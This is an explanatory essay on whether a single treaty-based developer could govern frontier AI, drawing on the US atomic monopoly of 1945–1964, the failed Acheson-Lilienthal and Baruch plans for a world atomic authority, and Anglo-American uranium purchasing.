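# Governing a dangerous technology through a single developer: historical cases and how far they apply to AI

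## What does it mean to put a dangerous technology in the hands of one developer?

A monopoly developer is the only body allowed, or in practice able, to make a given dangerous technology. It may be a government agency, a company with a state charter, or a consortium that several states or firms own jointly. In 1946 the United States made one federal commission the owner of nearly every American plant that could produce material for atomic bombs. That year, American officials also proposed a world authority that would play a similar role worldwide.

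Some writers now want the same for artificial intelligence. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the plainest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A single secure facility, set up by treaty, would train the most advanced AI models, and member states would outlaw such training everywhere else. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions differ.) Supporters of such plans often argue from history, pointing to the American atomic monopoly, the failed plan for a world atomic authority, jointly owned uranium enrichment plants, schemes between the world wars to internationalise aviation, and the satellite consortium Intelsat.

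### What there is to control

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the variety that weapons require (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*, 2009). Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235.

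Separating the two varieties of uranium is hard because they are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to exploit their difference in weight, which is about one percent. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes two methods. In gaseous diffusion, which American engineers devised in the 1940s, operators turned uranium into a gas and pumped it through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed a little faster. One barrier barely changed the mixture, so the gas had to pass through hundreds of stages, and the pumping consumed huge amounts of electricity. Modern plants spin the gas at high speed in cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift to the wall, and the slightly enriched gas near the middle flows on to the next machine in a long chain.

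Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium typically has 90 percent or more. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can be reconfigured to enrich it for weapons, so enrichment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Reactors create plutonium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, and chemical plants then extract it from the spent fuel. This extraction is easier than enrichment, but the fuel is so radioactive that workers need heavy shielding and remote handling. The Union of Concerned Scientists regards the shortage of usable uranium or plutonium as the main constraint on building a bomb. A chokepoint is a scarce input or step like this, which every builder needs and someone can control.

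An AI model, by contrast, consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which start out more or less random. During training, a program shows the model text or other data, compares its output (a prediction of the next word, for example) with the right answer, and adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly better. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times, then train the model further on particular tasks. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, this takes many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, whose processing power is usually called compute.

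A trained model's weights are a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, and when a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone may download that file. Unlike someone who steals enriched uranium, someone who steals weights leaves the owner's copy in place and can make more copies.

Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore control AI training by limiting compute. They argue that chips are physical and detectable and that every training method needs them, whereas data and algorithms vary. They suggested banning other developers from training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and cited an estimate that fewer than 100 actors, probably about 30, could at the time assemble enough chips to train a leading model. They acknowledge that the limit would have to come down over time, because better algorithms get more out of the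 same chips. It could have to come down quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite research in which the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a $100 million training run would cost $1 million four years later.

### Licensing, inspection and denial

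States have three weaker ways of controlling a technology, all of which allow more than one builder. One is licensing, in which a regulator permits several developers to build, each under conditions. The United States regulates uranium enrichment this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a proposed plant's safety and environmental effects, an independent board holds a hearing, and inspectors check the construction before any uranium gas may enter, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*. The NRC owns none of the plants. In late 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy counted two licensed centrifuge production plants, each under a different company.

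Inspection leaves nuclear plants with whoever already has them and sends outsiders to check for misuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection meant to detect whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. The IAEA reports more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites across 190 states in 2024. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives nearly 3,000 checks in 191 states, along with almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. Safeguards work only if states give inspectors access. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the agency's board, says that Iran let inspectors into only one power plant. The agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material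 it had been unable to check, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

Denial means that those who already have a technology refuse to sell outsiders the means to copy it. One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of 48 governments that follow shared export guidelines without a treaty. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, members keep a common control list, require IAEA safeguards as a condition of supply, and withhold help with enrichment plants from countries that worry them. Outsiders remain free to build their own plants if they can. In a chapter excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Rosenthal and Stern call secrecy and denial "waning assets" because industrialising countries eventually acquire the skills themselves.

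A monopoly usually needs some inspection to last, along with some way of denying others what they need to build the technology. Hausenloy and colleagues would have cloud-computing companies block large training runs and would restrict chip exports to countries that do not join. A monopoly also changes the evidence that an inspector needs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American plan of March 1946 for a world atomic authority, makes this point most fully. It argues that if any nation may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors must work out what each mine's owner intends, but if only the authority may mine, a mine run by anyone else is a "red light" as soon as it opens, whatever its stated purpose. The report applies the same reasoning to reactors.

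They also argued that, to stay competent, the controller had to build the technology as well as police it. An agency that only policed would soon know too little to recognise a new danger or a new method of evasion, and good scientists would not want to work there.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security while nations ran their own reactors. That now looks too strong. Governments never internationalised the production of nuclear fuel, yet the BlueDot Impact compilation counts only nine nuclear-armed states as of 2023, three of which acquired their weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Inspection was only part of the reason, because alliances, sanctions and sometimes bombing also limited the number. Still, the record weakens the claim that the only alternative to a monopoly is uncontrolled spread.

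### The choices inside a monopoly

Monopolies over a technology can differ greatly, partly in what they cover: knowledge, raw material, plants, the end product, or some mixture. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* treated each stage differently. It made the new Atomic Energy Commission the "exclusive owner" of plants that made fissile material, apart from research facilities too small to yield a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. The Commission also owned all fissile material, even what a private laboratory had lawfully produced. Uranium ore stayed in private hands, but anyone transferring it after mining needed a licence. Private research continued with the Commission's support, though under secrecy rules.

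The planners of the world authority extended its monopoly further, to the mines, because rich uranium deposits were few and they feared that nations would fight over them. In the plan, officially titled *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the officials who forwarded it to the Secretary of State stressed that it left other research as free as possible. The AI consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would likewise leave narrow AI, built for particular tasks, to everyone else. A smaller monopoly is easier for outsiders to accept, but it leaves them more ways to develop the dangerous technology themselves.

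The developer's owner can be one state, an alliance, a world body or a chartered company, and it can change over time. In 1992 Congress created a government corporation that took over the old American diffusion plants, and four years later it privatised the corporation. For AI, Hausenloy and colleagues want membership open to all nations, with the United States and China as possible champions. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, favours a coalition of democratic countries, provided that other countries receive major benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty.

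A monopoly can be legal, resting on a law or treaty, or practical, resting on a secret, scarce inputs or a lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. The United States had both kinds in 1946. Congress could forbid Americans to make fissile material, at home or abroad, but it could not forbid the Soviet Union to do so, and there the monopoly lasted only as long as the American lead. The 1946 plan, written by a group that included Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, named knowledge as one basis of the monopoly and acknowledged that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's work.

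Finally, the founders have to decide whether the monopoly is meant to be temporary. Congress expected to revise the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the technology developed, and said it would share industrial knowledge with other countries once there were enforceable safeguards. Forethought wants an AGI project to begin under explicitly interim rules and adopt permanent ones later. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), states first agree to restrict AI development, and a single global project is one possible condition for relaxing the restrictions. Everyone outside the project would stay restricted, so the monopoly would begin when the restrictions were relaxed for the project.

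### Reasons for and against

The basic reasons for wanting a single developer are these:

- It removes the race. Competing projects have an incentive to move fast and neglect safety, and a project without rivals could afford to slow down.
- It leaves fewer places to secure. A thief after model weights would face fewer systems with weak points, and one large project could spend more on defending them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that the larger prize might also draw earlier and more serious attacks.
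- It gives inspectors one place to inspect. They can know the lawful site thoroughly and treat similar work anywhere else as a violation.

And the basic reasons against:

- Whoever controls the only project could abuse that power, and no competitor would have the expertise or the motive to expose it. Forethought think for this reason that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though they call the question very uncertain. An international project has a version of the same problem, since it could become powerful compared with any one of the states that signed up to it.
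- It creates one point of failure. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that a central institution may be slow and brittle; they have rule-making bodies in mind, but a developer with no substitute has the same weakness. Even Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.
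- It may provoke those it leaves out. Forethought expect that a unified Western project would push China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal the weights.

The first reasons on the two lists can conflict. A monopoly that every major power joins would do the most to end the race, but it would also leave nobody outside it able to resist. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay that deliberately argues only against centralised power, concedes that separate projects may find it harder to coordinate on safety standards.

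### Why these five cases

The five historical cases are useful for thinking about AI because in each one governments seriously considered or tried placing a strategically valuable technology under a single or shared owner. The atomic cases are the most similar to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe chose to study early nuclear policy because leaders recognised the technology's power from the start, many of them saw it as a threat to human existence, and they had to make policy during an arms race while the science was still developing. They also note differences, including that states ran nuclear development in its first decades, while private companies lead in AI. Writers on AI also draw directly on these cases. Ho and colleagues, for example, cite the proposed world atomic authority as a precedent for an international body that would hold dangerous technology.

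Intelsat fits less well because communications satellites are not weapons. It still belongs with the other cases because many countries owned it jointly and it held a near-monopoly for a time, so there is a record of how the partners shared control.

Two of the five cases never got beyond plans. One was a world atomic authority that would have owned mines, and the other was an international body that would have taken over the world's aircraft. These failures are evidence about what states will refuse to sign, and why. Since neither body ever operated, we can't learn from them how well one would have kept its secrets, treated its members or caught cheats.

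## How long did the American government's monopoly on atomic energy last?

Unlike the world atomic authority and the international air fleet, the American atomic monopoly was put into practice. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The government's monopoly within the United States lasted much longer, because federal law kept all fissile material in government ownership from August 1946 to August 1964.

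### The wartime project

The American lead came from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Britain had started a concerted bomb programme earlier, but it had more urgent uses for its resources, so it paused the work and sent its experts to join the Americans as junior partners (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the American government published in August 1945, dates the main reorganisation of the American effort to December 1941, when Vannevar Bush, the head of the wartime research office, had to decide whether a bomb could be ready in time for the war.

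The army put General Leslie Groves in charge the following year. Nobody yet knew which route to a bomb would work, so his contractors built facilities for several at once. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion and other methods. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and chemical plants there extracted it. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. The project cost about $2 billion, and more than 100,000 people worked on it at its peak. Both materials worked, uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

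Roosevelt and Churchill had settled the terms of the partnership in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They reasoned that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste scarce resources, so the plants would be built in the United States. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials.

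The two countries agreed to share scientific research fully, but to share information about designing and operating large plants only when it would help finish the bomb quickly. This limit became important after the war, because by then Britain had the scientific knowledge it needed but not the engineering knowledge.

### Buying up uranium

The Manhattan Project depended on foreign ore. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* puts the project's total supply at about 9,100 metric tons of uranium by the start of 1947. About 68 percent came from the Belgian Congo, 13 percent from the Colorado Plateau in the western United States and 11 percent from Canada. Canada also refined the ore. Its government nationalised the mining company Eldorado in January 1944. According to Science for Peace, a Canadian organisation, Eldorado's refinery in Ontario was the only one in North America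 that could handle the Congo ore.

Groves saw that a rival would need ore too. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy up rights to uranium and to thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into another fissile material. Groves also ran an intelligence operation, Murray Hill, to locate deposits. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project avoided congressional oversight of the purchases by moving tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 the Trust persuaded the Belgian government to grant it exclusive rights.

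By December 1945 the Trust had a secret estimate of how much uranium and thorium its group of countries controlled. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter to the head of the Combined Policy Committee, reported that the group controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it and about 65 percent of the world's thorium. Its position was weaker in deposits not yet mined. South Africa, then within the British Empire, had 60 percent of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon exploit commercially, and Sweden had the other 40 percent. The Trust's group had only 35 percent of the very poor deposits that a country might mine in ten years or more if it ignored the cost, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest.

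The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Trust monopolised 97 percent of the world's known uranium. The letter makes a weaker claim, because it refers only to a share of current output. That share is a good measure of who can buy ore today, but a country willing to mine its own poor ore doesn't need to buy any. Groves recognised this possibility. He called Soviet deposits "far inferior" and thought they would probably stay out of use unless the Soviet government completely disregarded the cost. He also told the committee that the Trust could never control all the world's uranium and thorium, and that his figures were rough.

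### The law of 1946

The monopoly needed a legal basis in peacetime. Before the first test, Groves had argued in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead. That November, in the *Statement of Maj. Gen. L. R. Groves*, he asked the Senate for a single independent commission with complete authority over atomic energy.

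The U.S. Congress largely agreed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it the Manhattan Project's plants, materials, weapons, patents and technical records. The Commission owned the fissile material and the plants, but it could hire contractors to run the plants if they accepted frequent inspection. The president had to decide each year how much fissile material the plants would make, and any production of bombs needed his consent, renewed each year.

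Researchers could still borrow fissile material. Congress told the Commission to distribute enough for widespread independent work, but never enough for one applicant to build a bomb. The Act also provided for licences for civilian uses of atomic energy, but generally barred licensees from any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. Uranium reactors make plutonium as they run, so this rule prevented private ownership of nuclear power stations.

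Congress also tried to monopolise knowledge. The Act defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret unless the Commission decided it was safe to publish, whereas officials usually have to decide to make something secret. The definition was wide enough to cover an idea that a private scientist had come up with alone.

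The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate new employees and contractors' staff before they saw restricted data. Anyone who passed on the data to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it. Inventors could no longer patent inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and had to report them to the Commission. Congress revoked existing patents of this kind and compensated the owners.

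Only a joint resolution of Congress could end the ban on sharing industrial knowledge with other countries. The Act also provided that any treaty or international agreement Congress later approved would override conflicting parts of the Act. The national monopoly could therefore give way to the world authority that American diplomats were then proposing at the United Nations.

### Cutting off Britain

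British leaders expected the partnership to continue after the war, and they had written assurances that it would. Arneson reviews these assurances in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from the early 1950s. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation".

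The cooperation broke down within months. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. American officials worried about helping to build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also argued that any new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, where it could upset the negotiations over international control. By April 1946 British officials were complaining that they weren't getting the information they needed.

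Prime Minister Attlee then appealed to Truman. He argued that Britain was entitled to help in restarting its own project because it had given the project up during the war. He also complained that the Americans cooperated happily over ore, where they gained most, but much less happily where Britain would gain. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" meant basic science, and that he had never understood it to cover the design and construction of plants.

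The quarrel began before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, though people often blame the Act for the cut-off. The Act turned officials' refusal into a legal ban, which made it much harder for a later president to relent.

Britain had some leverage because it owned half of the Trust. In July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee assigned all the Trust's uranium to American weapons for the rest of the war, and the British members put on record that this would leave Britain without a reserve. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally. Britain then accumulated far more than its small programme could use, while the American programme ran short.

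Because of that shortage, the Americans resumed negotiations in late 1947. Under the arrangement of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, and Britain kept only what it needed for current work. In return, the three countries agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement and so ended Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. According to Arneson, the 1946 Act kept the Americans from sharing as much as Britain wanted.

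Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. The American refusal to share probably delayed that test, but it can't have been why Britain built a separate programme, since the British government had decided on one before the exchanges broke down. By refusing, the United States lost the chance to influence the programme as a partner.

### Loosening the monopoly at home

By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had atomic bombs, and Congress wanted private companies to develop nuclear power. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under commercial licences of up to forty years, once the Atomic Energy Commission had found that the type of reactor was of practical value. Companies under foreign control couldn't get a licence.

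The government still owned the fuel. A power company loaded the government's uranium into its reactor and paid a charge for using it. The government also owned the plutonium that the reactor created, and paid the company a fair price for producing it. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could take the fuel back. This arrangement allowed private investment in the industry while keeping all bomb-usable material in federal ownership.

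The law also relaxed the rules on sharing information abroad, allowing the Commission to give restricted data on reactors and the production of fissile material to partner governments that promised not to use it for weapons. The Commission could not share weapon designs.

In August 1964 the U.S. Congress (1964) repealed government ownership of nuclear fuel and allowed companies to own it under licence. Power companies could keep leasing government fuel until the middle of 1973, after which they had to own their fuel. From 1969 the Commission would enrich customers' uranium for a fee, in plants it still owned.

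How long the domestic monopoly lasted depends on which part one counts. Private companies could own power reactors after eight years and fuel after eighteen, but the old federal enrichment plants were privatized only in the 1990s. The ban on making atomic weapons without federal authority stayed in place throughout. In each case the government gave up its position by changing the law, and no American company forced it to do so by building an illegal plant. That isn't very surprising, since the government could inspect and prosecute anyone who tried, a power it didn't have over the Soviet Union.

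### How long Americans thought the lead would last

American officials badly wanted to know how long they had before a Soviet bomb. Gordin has collected their forecasts, which varied enormously:

| Forecaster | When | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | In 7 to 10 years, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | In 5 to 20 years |
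| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Possibly in 6 years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | In perhaps 2 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In 5 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

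The Soviet test came earlier than all of these estimates except Vandenberg's, and within six months he had raised his figure to five years. The CIA's most probable date was eight years after the first American bomb, but the Soviet Union needed four. Houghton likewise concludes, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, that the Soviet bomb took half the time the agencies had predicted. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, was more accurate than most. Time's *World War III Preview* reported his view that the Russians might build a bomb in three years.

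People with more secret information tended to make less accurate forecasts. Groves knew more about the project than anyone and gave some of the longest estimates, partly because he thought like an engineer. Physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them quite able to work out a bomb. Groves accepted that they could do the physics, but he regarded Soviet industry as the real obstacle. He also knew about the Trust's hold on uranium, which most other forecasters didn't.

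The businessmen who had built the plants encouraged Groves to expect a long monopoly. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, James Rafferty of Union Carbide, which ran the gaseous diffusion plant, estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build one like it without American knowledge, and five for the porous barrier alone. In 1948 Groves was still telling magazine readers that the Soviets would have needed a decade even with the project's complete blueprints. But Rafferty's estimate didn't apply to the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium and so didn't need a diffusion plant.

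Gordin also criticises the forecasters for being vague about what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean the time until the Soviets understood the physics, ran a reactor, tested a bomb or had a stockpile. Forecasters were still saying "five years" in 1948, as they had in 1945. And when several experts arrived at the same figure for different and even contradictory reasons, their agreement looked more reassuring than it should have.

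He notes that this was an easier problem than forecasting AGI, because the Americans had one rival to watch and already knew how to build an atomic bomb. They still misjudged how long their monopoly would last, which is a reason to be sceptical of confident claims about a developer's lead in AI.

### Why the lead was so short

Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb, which closely followed the design of the Nagasaki one. The Soviets had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos. Groves knew more about this spying than other forecasters did, but Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for it in his estimates. Stolen designs must have saved Soviet engineers some dead ends, but they couldn't remove the main causes of delay, which Gordin lists as the lack of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the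 competing needs of the civilian economy.

The Soviet Union also had able physicists, who had begun work on an atomic bomb in the middle of the war. They would have needed their skill even to use stolen documents. The American government had itself made valuable information public. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb would work, so later programmes did not have to fear spending a fortune on something impossible. Smyth's official history then described in outline how the Americans had built the bomb.

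The Trust's purchases did slow the Soviet project, but the chokepoint depended on two false assumptions. The first was that uranium was rare. Hardly anyone had looked for it before the war because it had few uses beyond making a yellow pigment, and once governments did look, they found that it was fairly plentiful. The second was that the Soviet government would care what its ore cost. Groves had concluded, probably correctly, that under normal conditions the Soviet economy couldn't support the effort required. But Stalin had prospectors search Central Asia for uranium, stripped factories from central and eastern Europe, and put the bomb ahead of the needs of a very poor population.

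I find this the most convincing of the explanations, and the British case gives it some support.

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Britain had more uranium ore than it could use, yet it tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. The comparison suggests that inside knowledge and a supply of uranium mattered less than how much a government was willing to sacrifice for speed. It can't isolate a single cause, though, because Britain also had a smaller economy than the Soviet Union and started its post-war programme without American plant designs.

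## Why did the plan for a world atomic authority fail?

While the United States still had the only atomic bombs, its government offered to hand its monopoly over to a world body. American, British and Canadian leaders had prepared for this offer in November 1945, when they declared that there could be no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. In December, Stalin agreed that the United Nations should have an Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem. The American government then needed a plan to put to the Commission.

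The committee in charge, chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, which also included Oppenheimer and three business executives. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Oppenheimer taught the others the science and wrote most of the draft. The consultants had expected only to list options, but after seven weeks they agreed on one. They set it out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

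### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report first considered a system in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. But peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps, so an inspector would have to judge the intentions behind lawful work.

Barnard and his fellow consultants cite an estimate that guarding a single gaseous diffusion plant would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent such checks as much as anyone. Each check would cast doubt on a government's good faith in front of its own citizens, and there would be endless quarrels over whether someone had bribed or threatened an inspector.

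The consultants thought rivalry was a bigger problem than any of this. Suppose two countries run reactors and both have promised not to use the plutonium in bombs. Each knows the other could break its promise quickly. Even a country that would prefer to comply then has a reason to start a secret programme as insurance. Inspectors can't remove that reason, because it comes from the plants that the treaty allows. So the consultants proposed to take the plants out of national control. They kept inspection in the plan, but wanted inspectors to have much less to do.

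### Dangerous and safe activities

The plan relied on the fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could become bomb material only with the help of a fair amount of uranium. Anyone who controlled uranium therefore controlled the start of every route to a bomb.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a weapon, or could do so after small alterations. The problems were finding the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that into a bomb. Barnard and colleagues sorted the field like this:

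- **Dangerous, and reserved for the world authority:** prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium; enrichment; reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it; research on atomic explosives.
- **Safe, and open to nations and companies:** radioactive tracers for medicine and science; small research reactors; and, with some supervision, power reactors that run on "denatured" fuel.

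Denaturing meant mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element, which would make it unusable in bombs but still usable for power. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the added isotope, but only with a complex plant and a lot of skill. They thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it. They also calculated that about half of all nuclear power would have to come from the authority's own reactors, because its dangerous reactors would generate roughly one kilowatt while making the fuel for each kilowatt produced by safe ones.

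Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme, and critics attacked it at once. A State Department notice published with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* shows that by 9 April, less than two weeks after publication, Groves had brought together leading Manhattan Project scientists to examine how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the idea was speculative then and that later experience has not supported it. The plan's division between safe and dangerous activities depended on denaturing. Without it, ordinary power reactors would have counted as dangerous, and the authority would have had to own the entire nuclear power industry or inspect it in the way the consultants considered hopeless.

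### From the mine onward

The new body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, survey the world for more, and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the enrichment plants and large reactors, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and take over research on atomic explosives.

The authority would own all fissile material and lease denatured fuel to countries. Barnard and colleagues saw the lease as an unobtrusive form of inspection, because it would give the authority's engineers a right to enter the reactor, where they could help the operators and notice any misuse. Only raw materials would need systematic inspection. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the country's government to open the site.

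A country could still seize the authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants accepted that no United Nations guard could stop a determined host, so they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". A government that sent soldiers into an international plant could have no innocent explanation, so the seizure would be a public warning. Other countries would have similar plants within their borders and could start making bombs too. Stockpiles would be small, and engineers would design the plants to be hard to convert to bomb-making.

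This arrangement would have given warning of a race to build bombs and let the main powers start from about the same point, but it would not have prevented the race. A country without any of the plants would have had to depend on a neighbour that had one.

### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, as the American delegate to the Commission and gave him the power to shape policy. Baruch addressed the Commission on 14 June in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), telling the delegates that they must choose "World Peace or World Destruction". He kept the idea of an Atomic Development Authority but attached new conditions.

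One was punishment. The consultants had left other nations to decide how to respond to a violation. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", in the text published by the American Institute in Taiwan, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that this could have included atomic attack. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, and Baruch also wanted to abolish this veto in atomic matters. Evatt's cable to Australian colleagues, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, records his words: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

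Baruch also insisted that the controls be in place before the United States stopped making bombs, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy*. His plan for the mines is less clear. Zaidi and Dafoe say that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, while Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, says that he proposed international ownership of all nuclear materials, including the ore.

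Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with his own plan. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators under its own laws. Two committees, one for exchanging scientific information and one for compliance, would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. The plan included no international ownership. The American consultants had started with much the same plan and rejected it.

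Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) says that Gromyko turned down the American plan at a closed meeting on 24 July 1946. When the Commission voted on 30 December, ten members approved a report containing the ban on the veto, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to Kihss's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Kihss was writing at the time.) The abstentions amounted to a veto because the report still had to go to the Security Council, where Gromyko was expected to oppose it. The talks continued, and the Commission's third report was on the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) in June 1948. The Commission dissolved the following year.

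### Who gives up what first?

Under any of these plans, the United States would eventually give up its bombs, its plants and its lead in knowledge, and the Soviet Union would give up the right to build a bomb and the secrecy that covered its territory. This created a sequencing problem, because the concessions couldn't all happen at once and one side had to go first.

Under the American order of steps, foreign geologists would survey the Soviet Union's uranium while the United States was still making bombs. In the first detailed Soviet attack on the plan, a writer in Pravda asked why the United States should be allowed to continue. The geologists would learn where the ore was, and perhaps where the laboratories and plants were. If the Americans then found a reason to withdraw, they would have lost almost nothing and gained a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American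 veto. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in 1946. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

Zaidi and Dafoe list the early survey among Baruch's changes, but the consultants, Barnard and colleagues, had also called control of raw materials the authority's first job and the condition for everything after it. They set no date for ending American bomb production, and they reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published the report in March 1946, so Soviet officials could read this reassurance.

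The order of steps the Soviet Union proposed looked just as bad to Washington. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before any inspectors were at work, so it couldn't have known whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret. American forces in Europe had shrunk after the war, and many officials regarded the bomb as the only thing that could hold back a much larger Soviet army. The Soviet Union would have taken a risk as well, because the Americans would still have had their engineers and their knowledge and could have rebuilt their arsenal faster than anyone else could build a first bomb.

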